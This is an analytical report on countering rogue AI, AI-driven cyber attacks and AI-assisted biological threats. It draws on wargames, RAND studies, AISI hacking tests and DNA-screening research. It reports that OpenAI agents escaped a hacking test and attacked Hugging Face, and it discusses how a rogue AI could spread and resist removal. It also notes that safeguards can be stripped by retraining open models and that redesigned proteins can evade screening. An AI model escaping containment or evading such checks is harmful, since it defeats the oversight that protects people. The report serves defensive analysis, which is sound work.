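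In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. After a terrorist attack, they would have wanted China in an international coalition. Against a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that guessed wrong could mobilise against the country whose cooperation it needed most.

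The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, and communications that would still work if the AI had taken over the telephone network.

About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercise is useful evidence of what such people would ask for, but not of whether it would work. The difficulty of attribution is realistic. After agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own, even though it had all their records.

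In the second half of every run, the players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

A month later, Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the exercise, assessed such options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread or soon will spread worldwide, threatens a catastrophe and can survive without human maintenance. He considers only what the United States could do alone and quickly, and leaves out slower international responses and local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

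The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, while the power grid that people depend on might fail. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

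Shutting down the internet is hardly more promising. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Switching these servers off would stop most name lookups after about a day. But people need the names far more than software does, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to hunt for those copies without the internet.

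Vermeer thinks that specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though they are highly speculative. He describes two kinds.

Digital vermin would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They could do this without finding or understanding the AI. They would need to break into computers, stay there, and change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

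Depriving the AI of computing power could help a great deal even if it destroyed no copies. In the earlier model of a self-copying offender, guardians who took 12 hours to remove each copy would lose, but they would win if vermin halved the rate of copying. However, hospitals and banks use the same computers, so the vermin could disrupt them too. The vermin may also arrive too late, because a rogue AI that takes over a machine has a strong reason to fix the flaw that let it in.

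Hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Like the rogue AI, it would have to break into computers. It would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts and has plenty of computing power, while staying under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer suspects that nobody can build a system that is both effective enough and controlled enough. The rogue AI needs no approval to act, but if an official had to spend one minute approving each of the hunter's deletions, clearing 100,000 computers would take more than two months of nonstop work. Without that approval step, people would be releasing a second AI that breaks into computers on its own initiative, and they would have to hope that it stops when the job is done.

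Legal access to data centres could make up for some of this handicap. The rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight to keep it, while governments and companies could give the hunter entire data centres. Vermeer thinks this might be enough to make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, provided that an AI's capability depends on how much computing power it has. More computing power would let the hunter run more copies and think for longer. Whether it can also make up for a weaker model is much less clear, since Kasparov beat 50,000 people who played chess against him as a team.

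The argument also depends on the rogue AI not already being in a data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were using OpenAI's computers, so they had plenty of legal computing power, but this also made them easy to stop once OpenAI understood what was happening. The owner of a large data centre can switch off a rogue AI that stays there, and an AI that leaves loses most of its computing power. This helps guardians only if data centre owners know what is running on their machines and are willing to act. An owner who has been deceived, or a government that wants the AI for itself, could let it keep running in a data centre.

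Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so preventing that situation matters most. He also recommends planning with other countries in advance, so that many quick local responses could take the place of a single drastic global response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly advises developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

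### Reaper and Welchia

Programs that find and delete other programs are nearly as old as computer networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It displayed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper, which travelled the same network and deleted Creeper. This was easy because the network had only a few dozen computers, Creeper did nothing to avoid deletion, and Tomlinson knew exactly how it behaved.

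The Welchia worm of 2003 is a better guide to what could go wrong. That August, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. A week later, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect.

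Welchia's searches produced enough traffic to overwhelm networks. The worm slowed Air Canada's check-in desks and, in September 2003, disrupted the computer system that the US State Department used to screen visa applicants. Its programmer had given it a crude kill switch by designing it to delete itself in 2004, but in August 2003 nobody could tell it to slow down. A hunter/killer AI would also have to search for its targets, which would be hiding.

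The FBI has since shown that a hunter can stay under control. In 2024 it set out to remove PlugX from computers in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used the program for spying. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send PlugX a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it did no other damage, obtained nine court warrants and cleaned about 4,258 computers. The operation took about five months, even though PlugX did not adapt or resist removal.

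## Cyber attack: finding flaws first and fixing them in time

Microsoft's fix for the flaw behind the Blaster worm protected only the people who had installed it. Even after someone finds and fixes a software flaw, thousands or millions of other people still have to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, for attackers as well as defenders, but it has done much less to speed up installation.

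### From flaw to fix

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 20-character name but never checks the length of what a user types. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully chosen one can make the computer run an attacker's commands. To find this flaw, an attacker and an employee of the company that wrote the program would both have to read the code, suspect that the check is missing, and type a long name to see whether the program crashes. The employee would then add a length check, while the attacker would turn the crash into an exploit, a working method of breaking in. This is why nobody has found a way to teach AI to find flaws without also making it useful to attackers.

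Responsible finders tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to write a fix, or patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. In the example, the new check would show them where to type a long name.

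| Stage | How AI helps defenders | How AI helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | They can search code before anyone uses it | They can search any released program, and may need only one flaw |
| Disclosure | It can prove to maintainers that a flaw is real | A flood of reports slows maintainers down |
| Patch | It can write and test the fix | Very little, unless word leaks out |
| Release | It can tell users which updates are urgent | It can work out the flaw from the fix |
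| Installation | It can find machines that still need the fix | It can find and attack the same machines |

### When more searching helps defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some cases, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple model shows why. A program has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and the defenders miss, so the expected number of usable flaws is 20*p*(1 − *p*). The last column of the table shows the result if only 80 percent of the defenders' fixes reach users in time, which changes the formula to 20*p*(1 − 0.8*p*).

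| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every fix arrives in time | Usable flaws if 80% of fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 4.1 |

When neither side searches much, attackers find almost nothing. As both search harder, attackers find many flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find nearly every flaw, and attackers have little left to exploit as long as the fixes arrive. In the last column, attackers still have about four usable flaws even when defenders find 99 percent of all flaws.

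The argument holds for AI and software only if the number of flaws falls as they are fixed. This is doubtful while programmers are using AI to write code faster than ever, because new code brings new flaws. Defenders also have to search about as hard as attackers do. Microsoft can afford to, but the small company that wrote a clinic's booking system may not search at all.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which is probably too pessimistic for defenders who search first. Two copies of the same AI model tend to find the same flaws, so a company that checks its code with the best available AI model before releasing the code should leave fewer flaws for an attacker with that AI model to find. This advantage lasts only until a better AI model comes out, when the company must search again.

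Even if all these conditions hold, we can't tell from the argument how long the dangerous middle period will last. If it lasts ten years, people who have to run a hospital during that time will get little reassurance from the argument.

### Found and fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and fix flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is cheap compared with an expert's time.

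Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied this kind of work to software in real use. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the project.

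The contest's systems had patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. Glasswing's figure was much lower, partly because many maintainers had only just received the reports. The two figures also measure different things. A patch counted in the contest if it passed the organisers' tests, whereas the maintainer of an actual project has to confirm that the flaw is real, make sure that the patch doesn't break anything else, and release a new version. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who do this in their spare time.

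Maintainers have since become much faster at fixing flaws. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). This is good evidence that the April backlog did not reflect a permanent limit on how fast maintainers can work. It also means that users have far more patches to install, and attackers have more patches to study.

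Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models may lie more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. A review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). This probably helps attackers more, because they need a working exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one. It also helps defenders, though, because an exploit proves to a busy maintainer that a report is worth reading.

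### The race to install PHP's fixes

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* in The Next Web reported that security researchers had alerted the developers after audits with OpenAI and Google models. In the episode, which people called PHP2Shell, defenders found the flaws first, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument requires, but word leaked early, and many feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

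Some defenders avoided the race with attackers by temporarily limiting access to their websites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

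This was a success for the defenders, though five days is too short to rule out undetected intrusions. The case was also unusually favourable because the flaws made the news and large organisations treated them as an emergency. Most patches arrive with no publicity, alongside dozens of others.

Ordinary patching is much slower. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be used by attackers. Mass attacks on such flaws typically appeared within about five days. If organisations patched at a steady rate, about 94 percent of vulnerable systems would still be unpatched on the fifth day, compared with 3 percent if they halved the number of unpatched systems every day.

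Delay is sometimes justified, because patches can cause outages. A hospital has to check that an update won't stop its scanners from working, and it may have to wait for a quiet night to restart them. Other delays are harder to defend. Attackers breached Equifax in May 2017 through a flaw that could have been patched in March, but the company had failed to find the vulnerable system.

### A flaw that takes years to replace

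Even when defenders find a weakness first, they may need years to remove it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

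Secrecy gives defenders a head start of unknown length. Two companies reached such results separately, so a third group with similar models could presumably do the same. Both companies brought their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, but they are rich, employ many engineers, and knew about the problem before anyone else.

Everyone else will probably take longer. A weak algorithm may be built into browsers, bank cards, cars and factory equipment, and two machines can't use a new one until both support it. SHA-1, a standard method for checking that nobody has altered a file, has been slow to replace. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a serious weakness in it in 2005, and researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI carried out a practical attack in 2017. The US standards agency, NIST, has told federal agencies to stop using it by the end of 2030.

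With encryption, there is the further problem that an attacker can record messages now and read them later. Michele Mosca, a specialist in quantum cryptography, expressed this as a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years a message has to stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years before attackers can break the old kind. There is a problem if

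*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a clinic's records have to stay secret for 10 years, the clinic needs 3 years to switch to new encryption, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in 8. Although the clinic will switch five years before then, any data the attackers copy before the switch will become readable when it is between five and eight years old, and no patch can make it secret again.

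An earlier discovery caused almost no trouble because it came before anyone had deployed the algorithm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. AI is most useful to defenders at this stage, when correcting a mistake only requires choosing another design.

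### Technical problems and political ones

The NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because the two sides have different kinds of problem. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

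In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) summarised the rest of Chismon's argument. An attacker's AI agent can tell whether an exploit has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked, since a week with no sign of attack could mean good security or an undetected intruder. The defender also works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cut off part of the business, as an attack might. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging each proposed use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

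This argument is convincing for organisations that run software, but less so for the companies that write it. A software company owns the code and can search it before any attacker has a copy. It can test a fix on its own machines, where a failure harms nobody. AI also gets a fairly clear signal of whether a fix worked, because the exploit should now fail and the program should still pass its other tests. The company has to fix the flaw only once for all its customers, while attackers who relied on it have to find another.

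A hospital has few of these advantages. It can't rewrite its suppliers' code or test an update on patients. AI helps most with the defensive work that software makers do and least with the work left to their customers, so Chismon and the optimists are both largely right, but about different defenders.

The NCSC hopes to narrow this gap for some of those customers. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The NCSC says nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on, so organisations shouldn't wait for the system. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that if good security requires the best AI tools, organisations and even governments will depend on the few companies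 that make them.

### Teaching AI to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need to develop offensive AI themselves. The argument starts from the scarcity of expert hackers. They have mostly concentrated on valuable targets, which is partly why small organisations with unusual software have been safe.

AI could end this protection even if it is mediocre at hacking. Suppose an expert's time costs $20,000 per target and half of the attacks succeed. Each success then costs $40,000, so a small firm with $15,000 to steal isn't worth attacking. If an AI agent costs $200 per target and succeeds once in 50 attempts, each success costs $10,000, and attacking the same firm becomes profitable.

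Zhuo and colleagues think that the safeguards AI developers put on their models won't prevent AI-enabled cyber attacks, because attackers can download a model and retrain it to remove them. They also argue that ordinary searches for flaws don't reveal which ones attackers will use or how they will combine them, but that an agent can reveal this by carrying out the whole attack on a test copy of the network. They propose better tests of every stage of an attack, agents trained to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine these agents to audited test networks. Developers would then use what the agents learn to train other agents that can only defend.

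The point about complete attacks is strong. A company with 5,000 unpatched flaws can't fix them all this week, but if its own agent uses three of them to get from the public website to the payroll records, the company knows to start with those three. Simulated attacks also give defenders some of the clear feedback that Chismon says they lack.

Their proposal for confinement looks less safe now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. A purpose-built hacking agent would also be worth stealing. Defenders may not need one, because the models that have since done best in Britain's hardest hacking test are general-purpose. Defenders could get much of the benefit by using existing models with relaxed filters on properly sealed networks.

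### AI attackers against live defenders

That test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with many recommended protections and left no deliberate way into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the target systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. The models started without any login details and had to work out new techniques and build their own tools.

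Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to beat the network. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it.

The result shows that good protections can't keep such models out if the models have time to work undisturbed. It is much weaker evidence about a network with active defenders. The computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to attacks, and an attack lasting 15 hours gives a security team many chances to notice it. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards and one of Windows' main defences for passwords, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

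*ZERO-APT* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing hacking tests in general, that they do not set attackers against an intelligent defence. A few recent experiments do. Most of the useful ones come from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI security tools and so has a commercial interest in the results.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two AI teams. Each team had 15 minutes to defend its copy of the same vulnerable computer while attacking the other team's copy. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their own machine, while the attackers knew only their target's address.

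| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept the service fully running | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders beat attackers if any patch counts as a success, but the difference disappears if defenders also have to keep the service running, which fits Chismon's point about live systems. A captured flag decided only three of the 11 matches that produced a winner. The team that had kept its service running better won the other eight.

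The comparison is harder on defenders than it looks, though. Attackers broke into 28.3 percent of the machines, so about 72 percent stayed secure, including many where the defender had patched nothing but the attacker still failed. With only 46 teams, a statistically insignificant difference also doesn't show that attack and defence are evenly matched. The models are also old by now.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested larger networks, first with an AI attacker alone and then with an AI defender working at the same time. On networks of 6 and 30 computers, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the best defensive arrangement. On a military-style network, the defender reduced the number of captured computers from 16 to zero. It did less well on a corporate network, where the attacker still got in but took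 three times as long and captured 45 percent fewer computers.

In one failed defense of the corporate network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system it was defending. The attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender.

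The network may matter more than the defending model. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Opus 4.6 attacked and defended two networks. The attacker got in on every run on the first network, while every run on the second ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The military-style network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also had strong protections before the defender started work. These experiments suggest that an AI defender adds a lot to a well-built network but can't be relied on to protect a badly built one.

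None of the test networks had employees using them, so a defender could block connections without disrupting anyone's work. That makes the results too favourable to defence. On the other hand, the defenders had no human help, and researchers have only begun to try tricks that might work especially well on AI attackers. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tests decoys meant to lure an attacking agent into an isolated copy of a system.

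### Organisations that can afford to keep up

A large bank or software company can probably defend itself against AI attackers, and may end up safer than before. It can search its code with the best models, join programmes like Glasswing that give defenders early access, and pay people to install urgent fixes within hours. It can also afford a well-built network and a security team, which Zero Energy lacked. For such organisations, the conditions on which Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends are at least achievable.

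The next few years are still dangerous for them, because they depend on smaller suppliers who can't do any of this and have a lot of old encryption to replace. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on the same day as the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British corporate networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. The agency warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it also told organisations that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

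### Organisations that patch late

AI has probably already made things worse for a small clinic or water company that takes two months to install a patch. It helps well-funded defenders find and fix more flaws, but each of those flaws then becomes public knowledge, and smaller organizations like these stay vulnerable until they install the patch.

Attackers seem to be starting to use this opportunity. In late September, the flood of patches had not yet led to a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using hacking frameworks meant for security testing, most prominently Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. *A Gingerbread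 House for LLM Agents* notes that criminals were using Artex in real intrusions within weeks of its release.

These attackers don't yet need a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, but they may soon have one. KBY Technologies cites AISI's estimate that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Nobody will be able to withdraw those models or monitor how people use them.

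An organisation in this position would probably gain more from automatic updates than from buying a defensive AI agent. The small model that locked itself out shows what can go wrong when nobody competent supervises an agent. Moving email and records to a large provider that patches its own servers would also help more, as would disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be online. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken into it.

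## Biological attack: why detection and treatment lag

A software company can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to make hundreds of millions of doses, and nurses have to inject people who are free to refuse. An engineer can unplug an infected computer, but nobody can recall a spreading virus, and most people have to keep meeting others to work, eat or look after their families.

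Defenders get several chances to stop a biological attack. AI companies can refuse to help the attacker, and DNA suppliers can refuse to sell them the DNA. If both of these safeguards fail, health agencies can notice the outbreak early, drug companies can develop a vaccine, and clean air and masks can slow the spread in the meantime. AI helps with most of these steps, but it helps least with the slowest ones.

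### A hundred days of doubling

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Suppose infections double every 7 days and nothing slows them. Over 100 days they grow by a factor of

2^(100/7) ≈ 20,000

If health agencies recognise the outbreak at 1,000 infections, there will be 20 million by the time the vaccine is ready. If vaccinating enough people took another four weeks, infections would grow another 16-fold to 320 million, close to the population of the United States. The model breaks down before then, because the virus runs out of people to infect and frightened people stay at home.

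If infections double every 7 days, detecting the outbreak a week earlier halves the final number. Cleaner air slows the growth itself. Suppose people pass the virus on five days after catching it, on average. Each person must then infect 2^(5/7), or about 1.64, others for infections to double every 7 days. If cleaner air prevents 20 percent of transmissions, each person infects only 1.31 others, so infections take almost 13 days to double and grow 230-fold in 100 days.

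| Change | Infections when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| None (detection at 1,000 infections, vaccine in 100 days) | 20 million |
| Detection at 125 infections | 2.5 million |
| 20% less transmission | 230,000 |
| Vaccine in 50 days | 141,000 |
| Detection at 125 infections and 20% less transmission | 29,000 |
| 30% less transmission | 16,000 |
| 40% less transmission | 700, and falling |

A modest cut in transmission helps more than an extra three weeks of warning because it applies to all 20 rounds of infection. A cut of more than about 39 percent would end this outbreak without a vaccine. But the cut has to hold wherever people infect each other, including at home. Stopping a faster-spreading virus would take a larger cut.

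### Refusals by AI models

In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards, including filters on both questions and answers, because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). An AI filter can check every request, but it may block a vaccine researcher, much as similar filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

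In September 2026 Anthropic reported five worrying cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked these conversations voluntarily and that no law requires such refusals. A competitor could therefore choose to allow similar conversations.

Refusals also offer little protection in open models, because users can retrain the models to remove the safeguards. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against retraining as safeguards added later.

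Specialised biology tools have even less protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study they cite, researchers judged that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the most dangerous data. This seems sensible for a small set of data, but biology has advanced partly because scientists share freely, and wider restrictions could slow the search for cures.

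### How much AI helps beginners

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resembled those involved in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

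Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, so it probably helped a little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

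AI helps far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full abilities.

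*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that wrong advice from the models helps explain the gap between the two studies. Many people attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. The article reanalysed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often made errors. Models released in 2026 were more accurate. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise warns against relying on inexperience for security. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes, but the point about wrong advice is convincing. If wrong advice was part of the barrier, that part is shrinking as models improve, even if novices remain just as unskilled. A repeat of the trial with current models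 would show how much of the barrier is left.

Trained biologists may be the greater worry, because they need less help. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored markedly higher on dangerous planning tasks with the model than with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from estimating actual risk. Even the laboratory trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

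### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. Nouri's proposed guardian inside a DNA synthesis machine would do much the same job. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

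Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the Nobel laureate David Baker in 2023 to test this with altered versions of ricin, a poison. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening.

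In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) then tested the problem on a larger scale and helped fix it. The German news site heise online reported that they used an open-source AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

| Test | Result |
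|---|---|
| Ricin variants, 2023, before the repair | Virtually none caught |
| More than 75,000 variants, before the repair | Thousands missed |
| The most dangerous variants, after the repair | 97% caught, 3% missed |

These rows cover different sets of sequences, so they do not show exactly how much the repair improved detection. The 97 percent that GlobalSpec reported covers only the variants the researchers considered most dangerous. All the variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as poisons. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, and redesigning one protein is much easier than designing a virus that can start a pandemic.

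This is still the part of biological defence that most resembles cyber security. Defenders found the flaw first, told the people who could fix it, and updated the software before they published. AI can help find the next gap in the same way. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be a significant challenge to predict which newly designed proteins could be dangerous, since no database will contain them.

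The remaining 3 percent matters less if suppliers tell each other and the police about suspicious orders, because someone who keeps trying will then leave a trail. This protection is weaker if a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, or avoid suppliers altogether. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) discusses desktop machines that make DNA without any gatekeeper. A 2023 American executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American safeguards in September 2026, and better screening software can't close that gap while nobody is required to use it.

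### Early warning from clinics and sewers

Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients have an illness they can't explain. This works well if the illness is severe and appears quickly. In Wuhan, doctors raised the alarm about Covid when they knew of only dozens of patients. This method fails if people spread the disease for a long time before they feel ill. HIV spread for decades before American doctors described AIDS in 1981.

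Metagenomic sequencing could catch such a disease earlier. A laboratory reads a huge number of genetic fragments from everything in a sewage sample, rather than testing for particular germs. Esvelt proposes looking for any sequence, known or new, that spreads exponentially, as every pandemic must. AI can help sort the fragments and pick out unusual ones.

A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic fragments there come from other sources. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city's residents catch the virus in a week, one fragment in 10 million comes from it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 100 from the virus, which is probably enough to notice. If only 0.01 percent of residents catch it in a week, the laboratory will find about one, and would have to read 100 billion fragments to find 100.

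Detecting an outbreak at half the size generally takes twice as much sequencing. If infections double every week, a laboratory has to double its sequencing for each extra week of warning. At an assumed price of $1,000 per billion fragments, sequencing a billion fragments a day would cost $365,000 a year. Three more weeks of warning would raise the annual cost to $2.9 million.

Simon Grimm and colleagues compared wastewater data with infection rates and found that the sensitivity of sewage monitoring varied widely between viruses and between studies. In a city of a million people, 1 percent is 10,000 infections in a week. Doctors would notice a severe disease long before that, so sewage monitoring is most useful for the diseases they miss.

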